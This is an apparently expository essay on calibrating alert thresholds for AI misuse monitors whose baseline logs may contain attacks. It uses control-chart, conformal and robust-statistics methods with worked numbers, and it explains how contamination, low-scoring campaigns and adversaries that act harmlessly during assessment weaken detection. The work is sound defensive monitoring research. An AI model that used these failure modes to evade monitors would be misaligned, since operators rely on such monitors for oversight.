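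The proof fixes the attack scores and the set of n₀ + 1 benign scores, which includes the new session's. The new session is equally likely to have any of these benign scores. At most α(n + 1) of all the scores can lie above the cut-off, and some of those are attack scores. Subtracting the attack scores above the cut-off and dividing by n₀ + 1 gives an upper bound on the chance that the new benign session raises an alert. In a large baseline, n₁/(n₀ + 1) is approximately ε/(1 − ε), and the bound becomes the formula for f derived above. For the log with 1,000 attacks, 71.2% of them above the threshold, the bound is 0.029%, as in the table.

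The lemma implies that the false-positive rate is below α if more than a share α of attacks score above the threshold. With a target of 0.1%, more than one attack in a thousand must score above the threshold, and almost any useful monitor will meet that condition. Bashari and colleagues warn that when the condition fails, for instance because outliers score lower than ordinary data, contamination can push the false-positive rate above its target. The upper bound α/(1 − ε) shows that the excess is small. With a 1% target and 5% contamination, the rate can't be much above 1.05%. The bigger problem with such a monitor is that it misses nearly all the attacks.

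Particle physicists face the same problem when they search for new particles, because they calibrate an anomaly score on data that should contain only known processes but may include some of the signal. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, use a stronger condition, that signal events tend to outscore background events at every level and not only at the threshold. Each draw from the contaminated sample can then be paired with a draw from a clean sample that is no higher. Contamination can therefore only increase the number of calibration scores above a new event, which raises the event's p-value. In their simulation, with 5% of the reference sample contaminated and a 5% target, only 0.9% of background events scored above the threshold. By the formula for f, about 83% of the contaminating events must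 have done so.

Saying that the method "fails safe" makes sense in physics, where the error to avoid is announcing a particle that doesn't exist. Statisticians call a test conservative when it raises fewer false alarms than it is allowed. In an AI monitor, the same behaviour lets attacks through. Contamination reduces detection, which the guarantee doesn't cover because it applies only to false alerts.

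Araz and Spannowsky list cases in which even the protection against false alarms can fail, such as adversarial contamination or signal in the data used to train the scoring model. Changes in the benign data can raise the false-positive rate more than contamination does. When Araz and Spannowsky stretched the background scores by 25% after calibration, with no signal present, the rate rose from 5% to about 10%. Contamination of 10% could have raised it to at most about 5.6%.

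Bashari and colleagues measured the loss of detection on image data. They took ordinary images from one collection of photographs and outliers from six others, then mixed them so that outliers made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the baseline. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the actual rate fell to 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%. The detector would have caught 1.17, 1.55 and 1.96 times as many outliers with a clean baseline. The gains from clean data were smaller in a second set of tests, where a clean baseline gave a false-positive rate of about 3% and the detector caught 1.06, 1.24 and 1.45 times as many outliers with it.

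These levels of contamination are much higher than any in the running example, but the ratio of ε to α is similar. At 5% contamination and a 1% target, the ratio is five, the same as for 5,000 attacks in a million at a 0.1% target. In that case the running example loses three-quarters of its detection, while the image detector lost only about half. The image detector was weaker, and its false-positive rate implies that only about an eighth of the outliers in the baseline scored above the threshold, so they raised the threshold less. To recover the lost detection, the researchers had people label the highest scores in the baseline and removed the confirmed outliers.

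### Contamination and sampling error

Even a clean baseline gives a slightly wrong threshold, because chance decides which benign sessions end up in it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of this error for continuous scores. If an operator uses n clean sessions to set a threshold with a target false-positive rate of α, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. Its standard deviation is about 1/√(nα) of its mean, so the relative error depends on the number of baseline sessions above the threshold. At a target rate of 0.1%, that number is about ten in a log of 10,000 and 1,000 in a log of a million. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) tested this by splitting a large image dataset into separate baselines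 of 10,000, and the false-positive rates closely matched the predicted distribution.

For the running example, the two errors compare as follows. The ranges cover the middle 95% of clean baselines.

| | 10,000 sessions | 1,000,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, clean baseline | 0.048% to 0.171% | 0.094% to 0.106% |
| Detection rate, clean baseline | 76% to 86% | 81.4% to 82.3% |
| Standard error of the threshold | 0.09 | 0.009 |
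| Rise in the threshold at ε = 0.02% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rise in the threshold at ε = 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Contamination of 0.02% is too small to distinguish from sampling error in the small log. In the large log, it is more than five times the standard error, even though it reduces detection only slightly.

As a rough rule, attacks above the threshold shift it by more than one standard error once there are more than √(nα) of them. With α = 0.001, that is about three in 10,000 sessions and 32 in a million. *A universal robustification procedure* (2022) proves more generally that a sample quantile keeps its usual distribution as the sample grows, provided that the number of contaminated observations grows more slowly than √n. If attacks are a constant share of the traffic, their number grows in proportion to n, so in a large enough log contamination always causes more error than sampling does.

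Contamination also increases the threshold's sampling error, because it moves the threshold further out, where scores are sparser. The variance of a quantile is p(1 − p)/(n × h²), where h is the density of scores at that point. With 1,000 attacks in a million sessions, the standard error rises from 0.009 to 0.022. In a log of 10,000 sessions with the same share of attacks, it is 0.22. Prendergast and Staudte found a similar problem with incomes, where even 10,000 observations can leave errors too large to ignore. These standard errors assume independent sessions. If a few heavy users produce much of the log, it contains less information than the same number of independent sessions would.

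A monitor's false-positive rate can be acceptable on average over many possible baselines but much too high for a particular one. Jiang and Yang make the same point about control charts, whose average performance can be acceptable even when a good number of them raise far too many false alarms. Over all clean logs of 10,000 sessions, the false-positive rate averages 0.1%, as planned, but 7% of the logs give a rate above 0.15%. The average wait for a false alert is about 1,110 sessions, longer than the planned 1,000, because the logs that produce very high thresholds lead to very long waits.

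The same review reports advice to use at least 300 observations when setting limits for a chart of individual measurements from a mean and a standard deviation, but stresses that no single minimum suits every chart. A monitor that uses conformal p-values with a 0.1% target needs at least 999 baseline sessions. With 300, the smallest possible p-value is 1/301, or 0.33%, so the monitor could never raise an alert. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest baseline score.

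Bates and colleagues adjust conformal p-values so that the false-positive guarantee holds for most individual baselines and not only on average. The adjustment protects against excess false alerts by raising the threshold, which contamination also raises. With 10,000 clean sessions, an operator who wants at least 90% confidence that the false-positive rate is no more than 0.1% must set the threshold at the sixth-highest score instead of the tenth. In the running example, this safety margin typically lowers detection from 82% to 78%. If the baseline contains ten attacks, detection is typically about 71% without the margin and about 55% with it.

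## Screening past data before setting limits

An operator who suspects that a log contains attacks can search for them before using the log to set a threshold. Process engineers screen factory records in a similar way in Phase I, when they set provisional limits from the whole record, investigate the points outside those limits and remove the bad ones. How well this works on an AI log depends mainly on how many attacks the log contains and how they are spread through it.

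### Trial limits and assignable causes

Jones-Farmer and colleagues describe the standard routine. The engineer calculates trial limits from all the data and investigates every point outside them. If the engineer finds a specific reason for a point, known as an assignable cause, and removes that cause from the process, they delete the point from the data. They then recalculate the limits and repeat the routine until the remaining data plausibly show only ordinary variation.

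*Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* (2020), a set of lecture slides, illustrates assignable causes with an eleven-year-old's science project. The boy recorded when his school bus arrived each morning and noted anything unusual. He could trace delays on his chart to a broken door opener and a new driver. In an AI log, an assignable cause might be a stolen account, a red-team exercise or a misconfiguration like the one behind Anthropic's break-ins.

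Suppose a log of a million sessions contains 5,000 attacks, and an investigator recognizes every attack she reads. The first trial threshold, set at the top 0.1% of scores, is 4.84, and nearly all of the 1,000 sessions above it are attacks. After she removes the attacks, the top 0.1% begins at 4.26. Further rounds lower the threshold to 3.79, 3.42, 3.21, 3.13 and 3.10, close to the 3.09 that a log without attacks would give. By then she has read about 5,000 sessions. About 900 attacks remain in the log, but they score below the threshold and barely affect it.

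A quantile threshold always leaves 0.1% of the log above it, so the routine has to stop when the investigator finds no more causes, rather than when no points are left outside. Someone who skipped the investigation and deleted everything above the threshold each time would have no stopping point. On a clean log, the first deletion would double the false-positive rate to 0.2%, and each later one would add about another 0.1%.

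Jones-Farmer and colleagues call it unwise to automatically delete points outside the limits, because little may be known about the process in Phase I. The model behind the limits could be wrong, and the points could be normal variation. In their example, a chart of sample ranges was designed to raise at least one false alarm in 10% of stable data sets. The actual rate was 21.5% with 30 samples of five normally distributed measurements, and 91.8% with heavy-tailed measurements.

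If the assumed score distribution is wrong, repeatedly deleting sessions above the limit makes the error worse. In the earlier example of exponentially distributed scores, the three-sigma limit (the mean plus three standard deviations) is 4, and 1.8% of benign sessions exceed it. Deleting those sessions lowers the limit to 3.43, so additional benign sessions exceed it and are deleted in turn. After several more rounds, the limit settles at about 2.93, and 5.3% of benign sessions exceed it. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* warns of the same bias when engineers remove valid data.

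The requirement to remove the cause before deleting data needs some adjustment for AI monitors. A factory can repair an overheating oven, but an operator who bans one attacker can't prevent the next. The operator can still delete the attack from the calibration data, because the threshold is supposed to describe benign sessions. The requirement still makes sense for odd benign sessions. If a faulty test program filled the log with garbled, high-scoring sessions, the operator should delete them only after fixing the program, or similar sessions will keep raising alerts.

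Analysts can find some causes without looking at scores. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* gives the example of social media surveillance, where analysts need to separate people's posts from bots' posts before they study the process. Removing red-team sessions by account works the same way and, unlike deletion by score, doesn't trim the upper tail of the benign scores.

### Masking and swamping

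Outliers can widen trial limits enough to hide themselves or other outliers, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose 95% of the data come from a standard normal distribution and 5% from one with its mean shifted up by 4. The overall mean is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and the variance is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 1.76. The upper three-sigma limit is therefore 0.2 + 3 × √1.76 = 4.18, compared with 3 for clean data. Raising the limit from 3 to 4.18 reduces the share of shifted points it catches from 84% to 43%.

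Repeating the screening can recover much of the loss. The following results are for a large data set in which everything above the limit is deleted in each round:

| Share of points shifted | First limit | Shifted points above it | Final limit | Shifted points deleted in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | – | 2.97 | – |
| 5% | 4.18 | 43% | 3.08 | 82% |
| 10% | 5.09 | 14% | 3.31 | 76% |
| 20% | 6.46 | 0.7% | 6.41 | 0.8% |

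At 5% contamination, the first round removes enough shifted points for later rounds to detect many of the others. At 20%, it removes so few that the limit hardly changes, and the procedure stops with almost all of the contamination still in the data.

Higher scores don't necessarily make a large group of attacks easier to find. Suppose a share ε of the data all have the same very high score h, so that the rest are negligible in comparison. The mean is then εh and the standard deviation is h√(ε(1 − ε)). The group lies above the three-sigma limit only if

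1 − ε > 3√(ε(1 − ε)),

which simplifies to ε < 1/10. If the group makes up a tenth of the data or more, the limit stays above it however large h is. For the same reason, no point in a set of ten can exceed its own three-sigma limit.

Masking also occurs in real data. Schoonhoven and Does (2012), in *A robust standard deviation control chart*, work through 20 samples of four measurements of a plastic's melt index, a measure of how easily it flows when molten. They estimate the standard deviation from the range of each sample. The upper limit is initially 20.80, and only the third sample, at 28.65, exceeds it. Removing that sample lowers the limit to 18.38, and the fourth sample, at 18.94, now exceeds it. After they remove both, the limit is 16.97 and no remaining sample exceeds it. The estimated standard deviation falls from 8.96 to 7.31.

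Cabana and Lillo write in *Robust Multivariate Control Chart based on Shrinkage for Individual Observations* that repeated screening can deal with a few very extreme observations but misses more moderate outliers. The earlier case of 200 attacks with extreme scores is an example of what screening can deal with, since one round would remove them all and bring the Shewhart limit back from 3.79 to about 3.09. Their claim about moderate outliers is too pessimistic for a single score when contamination is low, as the 5% row shows. At the contamination levels considered plausible for most monitors, masking matters less across the whole log than within a small part of it, such as one customer's sessions.

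The opposite error is swamping, in which outliers distort the limits so that ordinary points fall outside them. A large volume of unusually uniform, low-scoring traffic can have this effect. Suppose a distillation campaign makes up a fifth of a log, and its prompts score close to the benign average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The overall standard deviation falls to 0.90, and the Shewhart limit for a 0.1% target falls from 3.09 to 2.78, which raises the false-positive rate to 0.27%. With a quantile threshold, the false-positive rate would rise much less, to at most 0.125%.

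Screening whole samples can also discard good data along with bad. The third melt-index sample contained 280, 228, 228 and 221, and only the 280 looks unusual. When Schoonhoven and Does screened individual measurements instead, the first round removed one measurement from each of the two suspicious samples, whereas the range method had removed all eight.

Transforming the scores can also hide outliers. Analysts often take logarithms or use a similar transformation to make skewed data look normal, which pulls in the highest values. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* therefore advises against transforming Phase I data to normality before plotting them and checking whether the process is stable.

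### Scattered and concentrated attacks

Diffuse and localized contamination need different kinds of screening. Diffuse contamination is equally likely to affect any measurement. In an AI log, it would come from many unconnected attackers who each make an occasional attempt. Localized contamination affects every measurement in a sample, and would come from attacks concentrated in one group of accounts, one customer or one week.

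Suppose the log contains 10,000 customers with 100 sessions each. For benign customers with the same underlying behaviour, the average score per customer has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a limit of 0.31 on that average would flag one benign customer in a thousand. A single attack with a score of 4 would raise its customer's average by 0.04, so this check would almost certainly miss it, and the operator has to look at individual sessions to find it.

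Now suppose one customer's sessions are all attacks, but each has an expected score of only 0.5. Fewer than one in 200 of these sessions would exceed the ordinary threshold of 3.09, but the customer's average would exceed 0.31 about 97% of the time. Grouping by customer can therefore reveal a campaign whose individual sessions look harmless.

Real customers differ, which makes this much harder. A chemistry company's sessions will score higher on a weapons classifier than a travel agent's. If benign customers' underlying averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit must rise to 0.98 to keep the same false-positive rate. Only about 7% of customers like the one just described would exceed it. The operator could compare chemistry companies only with one another, but would need to know which customers are chemistry companies.

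Process engineers face the same choice when they decide which measurements to group together, a practice known as rational subgrouping. Jones-Farmer and colleagues recommend sampling each machine separately rather than sampling the machines' combined output. Grouping a log by week would help an AI provider find a short campaign, but the provider might miss a customer who attacked at a low rate all year. It can make sense to group the same log in several ways, but each extra grouping adds false alarms, so investigators will have more benign cases to read.

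### Screening samples and then measurements

Schoonhoven and Does proposed a procedure in 2013 that handles both kinds of disturbance. It estimates the ordinary spread of a process from samples of a few measurements each, in four steps:

1. Make a robust first estimate of the standard deviation. For each sample, calculate the interquartile range, which for five measurements they take to be the distance between the second-smallest and the second-largest. Drop the lowest fifth and the highest fifth of these ranges, average the rest, and divide by a constant that converts the average into a standard deviation.
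2. Screen whole samples. Convert each sample's interquartile range in a similar way, and drop the sample if the result is unusually large or small compared with the first estimate. For samples of five, the upper limit is 3.22 times that estimate. A sample with one wild measurement usually stays in, because the interquartile range ignores its highest and lowest values.
3. Screen single measurements. Make a new estimate of the standard deviation from the remaining samples. Subtract each sample's trimean, a weighted average of its median and quartiles, from its measurements. Remove any measurement that is then more than three estimated standard deviations from zero.
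4. Make an efficient final estimate. Average the ordinary standard deviations of the remaining samples and divide by 0.980, because the screening also removes some good measurements and would otherwise make the estimate about 2% too low.

The procedure includes the last step because robust estimates waste information when the data are clean. On clean data, a chart that used only the first estimate needed 6.7 samples on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation in the process mean. The full procedure needed 5.5, and a standard chart without screening needed 5.2. Schoonhoven and Does set the centre of the chart with a similar sequence of screenings.

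They tested the procedure by simulation, with 50 or 100 baseline samples of five or nine measurements and 50,000 runs. Besides clean data, they used four models of contamination. In two of them, each measurement had a 5% chance of coming either from a distribution with four times the usual spread or from one shifted up by four standard deviations. In another, each had a 5% chance of receiving a random positive addition from a strongly skewed distribution. In the last, every measurement in a tenth of the samples came from the wider distribution. The average numbers of samples before an alarm, for 50 baseline samples of five, were:

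| Baseline | Standard chart, no shift | Standard chart, shift | Screened chart, no shift | Screened chart, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 489 | 5.2 | 543 | 5.5 |
| 5% of measurements with a wider spread | 43,000 | 20.2 | 898 | 6.7 |
| 5% with a skewed addition | 24 billion | 62,000 | 723 | 6.2 |
| A tenth of samples with a wider spread | 23,000 | 32.8 | 843 | 6.6 |
| 5% shifted upwards | 12,000 | 32.3 | 1,343 | 8.6 |

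When the baseline data were contaminated, screening brought the detection time most of the way back to its value for clean data. Screening worked least well when some measurements were shifted upwards, the case most like the worked example of attacks on an AI system. Even then, it cut the average detection time from 32.3 samples to 8.6.

The two very large averages come from a few very bad simulated baselines, which produced limits that later samples almost never crossed. For a monitor, the probability of an alarm on a single sample is a better guide. After the shift, the standard chart had a 21% probability of an alarm with a clean baseline and 5% to 8% with the contaminated ones. With screening, the probability was 20% with a clean baseline and 16% to 19% with the contaminated ones.

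An operator could treat customers or days as the samples, but shouldn't adopt the constants, because Schoonhoven and Does derived them for normally distributed data. The procedure deletes points without requiring anyone to find a cause, and the constant 0.980 corrects for those deletions only if the benign measurements are normal. With skewed monitor scores, the procedure would cut off part of the benign tail and leave the threshold too low. The two rounds of screening would still help the operator choose which customers and sessions to investigate.

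The operator would also have to screen each group's average score, as well as its spread. If a customer's sessions are all attacks, with an average score of 4 and the usual standard deviation of 1, the scores will look normal after the customer's own trimean is subtracted. Schoonhoven and Does's method would catch such a group when setting the centre of the chart, because that step compares the samples' trimeans with one another.

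### Clusters in time

Screening by score requires some idea of what ordinary scores look like. Another approach is to check only whether the high scores are bunched together. Wu (2025), in *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns*, marks each observation 1 if it reaches a chosen cut-off and 0 otherwise. If the process was stable and the observations were independent, every ordering of the ones and zeros is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the original data.

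Wu uses two statistics. The first is the number of unbroken runs of ones. If there are unusually few runs for the number of ones, the high values are clustered. For example, three ones among five observations can be ordered in ten ways, six of which have exactly two runs. The second is the scan statistic, the largest number of ones in any window of a fixed length, which also shows which window to investigate.

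Wu designed the charts to raise a false alarm in 0.5% of stable data sets. In simulations with 50 or 100 observations, the actual rates were between 0.39% and 0.59% for normal, skewed and heavy-tailed data. The charts detected changes better than three existing methods on heavy-tailed data, but worse on exponentially distributed data. The weaker detection on exponential data is a drawback for AI monitors, whose scores may also be strongly skewed.

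Wu also applied the charts to 40 sample averages from piston-ring manufacturing and marked the highest eight. Five of the eight fell within a window of six samples near the end of the record. The probability of at least that much clustering by chance was 1.2%.

An operator could use the same method on daily alert counts. Take a quarter of 91 days and mark the 18 days with the most alerts. If a week-long campaign accounts for seven marked days in a row, the probability of such a run occurring anywhere in the quarter by chance is less than 1 in 2,900. This calculation assumes that days are independent and equally likely to have high counts. If most customers use the system at work, high counts will cluster on weekdays even without an attack, so the operator should first adjust for the day of the week.

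If a change shows up, the data before and after it may not belong in the same baseline. Jones-Farmer and colleagues illustrate this with a process whose mean is 100 for 20 observations, 101 for the next 30, and then 99. Limits calculated from all the data would not properly fit any of the three periods.

### When a log can't supply its own baseline

Walter Shewhart wrote in 1939 that choosing the sample used to set the limits was usually "the most difficult job of all", as Jones-Farmer and colleagues report. Screening this sample helps only under certain conditions, each of which can fail in an AI log.

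Screening treats the majority as normal, so most of the data must be benign, both in the log as a whole and across the units the operator compares, such as days. Suppose an operator sets a threshold from a new model's first week, and a large campaign moves to the model on its second day, much as MiniMax did within 24 hours of a release. Six of the seven days then contain the campaign, and comparing the days would flag the first, the only clean one, as the anomaly. Comparing that week with an earlier model's traffic might reveal the problem, but any difference could also come from people using the new model differently.

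Screening can find attacks only if their scores, or at least the average scores of their groups, differ from those of benign sessions. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in its worst break-in, so a search based on that monitor's scores could easily have missed it. Leaving such an attack in the data barely moves the threshold, but it does harm if the operator concludes that the log is clean or uses it as benign examples to train the next monitor.

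Comparing periods or groups also works only if the attacks are unevenly spread. Suppose the 5,000 attacks in the worked example were present at a constant rate from the first day of a 13-week log. At the contaminated threshold of 4.84, each week would have about 77 alerts, give or take nine, and a control chart would show the process as in control. If the same attacks had all come in one week, nearly all of the 1,000 alerts would have fallen in that week.

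Starting to monitor earlier doesn't solve the problem if an attack was present from the start. Some control charts begin after only a few observations and update their estimates as they go, but Jones-Farmer and colleagues warn that most of these perform poorly when the process was out of control from the beginning. In that case, the operator has to read high-scoring sessions or find a baseline elsewhere.

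Screening sessions by reading them works only if investigators can recognize an attack, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags. Suppose investigators recognize 80% of the attacks they read in the log with 5,000 attacks. The high-scoring attacks they miss will stay in the baseline however many rounds they complete. The threshold will settle at about 3.44 instead of 3.09, and detection at 71% instead of 82%, the same as for an unscreened log with 1,000 attacks. The opposite mistake has a smaller effect. If investigators wrongly confirmed a tenth of the high-scoring benign sessions as attacks, the false-positive rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.11%.

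Finally, a perfectly screened baseline determines the false-positive rate, but the operator can predict how many attacks the threshold will catch only if future attacks resemble past ones. In the worked example, the clean threshold catches only 14% of attacks with an average score of 2. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an adversary that behaves exactly like a harmless system until the assessment ends.

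The attacks removed during screening are a poor sample, even of past attacks. The investigator found them because they scored above a trial threshold, and every trial threshold was at least as high as the final one. So an operator who tested the final threshold on these attacks would measure a detection rate of 100%, when the true rate for attacks of the same kind is 82%.

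## Control limits that tolerate contamination

An operator who can't find every attack can leave the remaining attacks in the log and calculate the limit from statistics that those attacks barely affect. In the log with 5,000 attacks, a limit based on the median is 3.11, compared with 3.09 for a clean log and 4.84 for the empirical quantile. The median-based limit is stable because it ignores the highest scores, but the threshold lies in that range, so the operator has to assume how benign scores are distributed there. Another kind of limit doesn't need this assumption, but it requires an upper bound on the number of attacks and produces extra false alerts.

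### Robust measures of centre and spread

The median is the middle value in the sorted list of scores. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, measures spread as the median distance of the scores from their median. For normal data the MAD is 0.674 standard deviations, so statisticians multiply it by 1.4826 to estimate the standard deviation. The interquartile range is the distance between the scores a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the sorted list, and statisticians divide it by 1.349 for the same purpose. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest scores and averages the rest.

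Estimates that resist bad data are less precise on good data. An estimate's efficiency is the variance of the mean (or, for estimates of spread, the variance of the standard deviation) divided by the estimate's own variance, when the data are clean and normal. The median's efficiency is 64%, so it needs about 1.57 times as many sessions as the mean to be equally precise.

| Estimate | Measures | Breakdown point | Efficiency |
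|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Centre | 0 | 100% |
| Median | Centre | 50% | 64% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | Centre | 10% | 94% |
| Hodges–Lehmann | Centre | 29% | 95% |
| Standard deviation | Spread | 0 | 100% |
| MAD | Spread | 50% | 37% |
| Interquartile range | Spread | 25% | 37% |
| Shamos | Spread | 29% | 86% |

The Hodges–Lehmann and Shamos estimates lose less precision because they use pairs of scores. Hodges–Lehmann is the median of the averages of all pairs, and Shamos is the median distance between the two scores in a pair, multiplied by 1.048. A pair is clean only if both scores are, so when a share ε of the data is bad, clean pairs make up (1 − ε)² of the total. The estimates break down when clean pairs fall to half the total, at ε = 1 − 1/√2, or 29%. A million sessions form half a trillion pairs, but a random sample of pairs gives nearly the same answer.

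Park and colleagues tested the estimates of spread on ten samples of five measurements, one of which they raised by 50 standard deviations. They used each method to estimate three standard deviations, so the right answer was 3. The ordinary standard deviation averaged 9.85, the MAD 3.14 and Shamos 3.23. On clean data, the mean squared error was 0.12 for the ordinary standard deviation, 0.31 for the MAD and 0.16 for Shamos.

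In the running example, nearly all of the 5,000 attacks score above the median. The median therefore rises to 0.006, the value that 50.25% of benign sessions score below. The scaled MAD rises from 1 to 1.006. The limit is then 0.006 + 3.09 × 1.006 = 3.11, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.092% and catches 81.2% of attacks, compared with 20.0% for the quantile threshold. Limits based on Hodges–Lehmann and Shamos come to 3.13, and the Shewhart limit is 3.23.

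The median and the MAD don't depend on how high the attacks score. The 200 extreme attacks that raised the Shewhart limit to 3.79 would leave the median-based limit at 3.09. Low efficiency matters little in a log this large. The median-based limit has a standard error of about 0.004, compared with 0.002 for the Shewhart limit and 0.009 for the quantile.

If a monitor uses a coarse score, such as 1 to 10, and gives more than half of all sessions a 1, the median is 1 and the MAD is zero. The limit is then also 1, and every session with a higher score raises an alert. The interquartile range can also be zero for the same reason. An operator with such a monitor would need a finer score, perhaps an average over several runs, before using either measure.

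### Robust and ordinary charts in simulations

Park, Ouyang and Wang (2022), in *Development of robust X-bar charts with unequal sample sizes*, simulated charts of sample averages that should give a false alarm every 370 samples. The baseline had 15 samples of ten normally distributed measurements. In the contaminated version, they raised one of the 150 measurements by 20 standard deviations. The average run lengths over 100,000 simulations were:

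| Centre and spread | Clean baseline | One bad measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 369 | 15,166 |
| Median and MAD | 481 | 529 |
| Hodges–Lehmann and Shamos | 386 | 474 |

A very long run means the limits are too wide and the chart would be slow to detect a real change. On clean data, the ordinary chart comes closest to its designed run length, while the median chart averages 481 because its limits are noisier.

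The same simulations show that methods that are optimal for clean data can do worse under contamination. When the samples had 3, 10 or 17 measurements, it was best to give larger samples more weight when combining them in an ordinary chart. This reduced the average run length on clean data from 476 to 367. But the bad measurement was in one of the largest samples, and the same weights raised the average run length under contamination from about 6,200 to about 66,000.

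In *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts*, Alakent and Mutlu (2016) contaminated up to 20% of the baseline, a much larger share. Their charts track the standard deviation within each sample and are again designed to give one false alarm every 370 samples. When the heaviest contamination came from a skewed distribution and was scattered through the baseline, which resembles attacks with high scores, the ordinary chart gave a false alarm every 38.5 samples. A chart based on Qn, another estimate that uses distances between pairs, gave one every 364.

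Contamination causes more false alarms on a chart of standard deviations, unlike on the charts of averages, because it raises the chart's lower limit until ordinary samples fall below it. A monitor has no lower limit, so contamination would make it miss more attacks without adding these false alarms. With heavy contamination from a symmetric distribution, the ordinary chart took an average of 481 samples to detect a 40% increase in the spread, compared with 288 for the best robust chart.

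The ordinary standard deviation was the most accurate estimate on clean data, and also when a fifth of the measurements came from a distribution with up to about twice the usual spread. When skewed contamination was light, control limits based on it also detected changes faster than those based on the robust estimates.

When contamination filled whole samples, the best charts used the ordinary standard deviation within each sample and a robust average across samples. This cut the time to detect a change from 471 samples to as few as 66. Robust estimates within a sample couldn't help, because every measurement in a bad sample was bad. The same would apply to an AI log in which a few customers send nothing but attacks. The operator could summarize each customer's sessions in the ordinary way and then take a median over customers.

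### The far tail

All these simulations used normally distributed benign data, and Park, Ouyang and Wang acknowledge that this limits the practical use of their charts. A monitor with a strict false-alarm target depends even more on that assumption. The median and MAD describe the middle of the benign scores, so to set a threshold at the top 0.1%, the operator multiplies the spread by 3.09, a number taken from the normal distribution rather than from the log.

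Suppose benign scores follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its scaled MAD is 1.077, so the limit is 3.09 × 1.077 = 3.33. A share of 1.04% of benign sessions exceeds it, ten times the target, which means about 10,400 false alerts per million sessions instead of 1,000. The right multiplier would have been 5.47. Skewed scores do even more damage. These are the false-positive rates on a clean log with a target of 0.1%:

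| Limit | Normal | t, 5 degrees of freedom | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median + 3.09 × scaled MAD | 0.10% | 1.04% | 5.5% |
| Mean + 3.09 × standard deviation | 0.10% | 0.52% | 1.7% |
| Empirical quantile | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The ordinary Shewhart limit does better than the robust one in both non-normal cases. Unusually high benign scores increase the standard deviation, which partly corrects the limit, but the MAD is as insensitive to these scores as it is to attacks.

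The operator can't tell from the number of alerts whether the assumption holds, since a heavy benign tail can look like attacks. The operator could instead try to estimate the tail's shape from the data. One standard method fits a curve from extreme-value theory to the scores above a fairly high cut-off and extrapolates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tested this method with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. The rates were between 0.01% and 0.16% on four datasets with few variables, but drifted above the target on datasets with many variables. However, the curves in these tests were fitted to scores from normal training data. In an unlabelled log, the scores above the cut-off are the most likely to include attacks, and fitting the curve to them would count those attacks as part of the benign tail.

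A quantile avoids the problem only if there are enough representative benign sessions to estimate the tail. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) shows that 150 normal images can't guarantee a false-positive rate of 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the threshold. That guarantee takes 299 independent images, and the same guarantee at 0.1% takes 2,995. Although extrapolation is the main weakness of robust limits, it is also part of their appeal, because it lets them work with less data.

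### Fitting the benign distribution to the middle

Geneticists have a similar problem when they test thousands of genes at once. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) discusses studies that compare gene activity in two groups of patients and give each gene a z-value. For a gene that doesn't differ between the groups, the z-value should in theory follow a standard normal distribution, which statisticians call the null distribution. The central hump of the histogram was clearly wider than this distribution in a study of breast cancer patients, and narrower in a study of HIV patients.

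To fix this, Efron estimates an "empirical null" from the hump itself. He assumes that most z-values near zero come from genes that don't differ, which he calls the zero assumption. The logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola, so he fits a parabola to the logarithm of the histogram near zero. The position of the parabola's peak gives the mean of the null distribution, its curvature gives the standard deviation, and its height gives the share of genes in the null. For the HIV data, these were −0.11, 0.75 and 93%.

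The choice of null distribution greatly changed the results. In the breast cancer study, a standard procedure found 107 genes that differed with the theoretical null and none with the empirical null. In the HIV study, switching from the theoretical to the empirical null raised the number from 22 to 180.

An operator could do the same with a monitor's scores, for instance by fitting a normal curve to those between −1 and 1. Only about 7 of the 5,000 attacks in the running example score below 1, so the fitted curve would match the benign distribution almost exactly, and the limit would be very close to 3.09. The operator could also use the fit to estimate how many attacks the log contains.

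This answers part of the objection, because the operator no longer has to know the benign mean and spread in advance, but the assumption about the tail remains. Suppose again that benign scores follow the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and that the log is clean. A normal curve fitted to the very peak has a standard deviation of 0.91 and accounts for only 87% of the sessions, so the operator would conclude that the other 13% were attacks. The limit would be 2.82, and 1.9% of benign sessions would exceed it, which is worse than with the MAD.

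The zero assumption can also fail. A distillation campaign with scores near the benign average would add sessions to the hump, and the operator would mistake them for part of the benign distribution. *Large Scale Signal Detection* (2015) calls the assumption prone to bias and proposes estimating the centre and spread with a robust linear regression instead. But some assumption is unavoidable, as Efron acknowledges, because the scores alone don't determine which mixture produced them.

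Even when the assumptions hold, estimating the null makes results less precise. In Efron's simulations, it multiplied the standard errors by two or three in the range where decisions were close. Jin and Cai warn in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* that a seemingly negligible error in the null can greatly change later results. In the running example, a 1% error in the estimated spread changes the false-positive rate by about 10%. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) compared several choices of null on one protein dataset. A null based on the MAD led to 102 discoveries, while Efron's method led to between 200 and 240. The paper also had measurements known to show no effect, and a normal curve didn't fit them very well.

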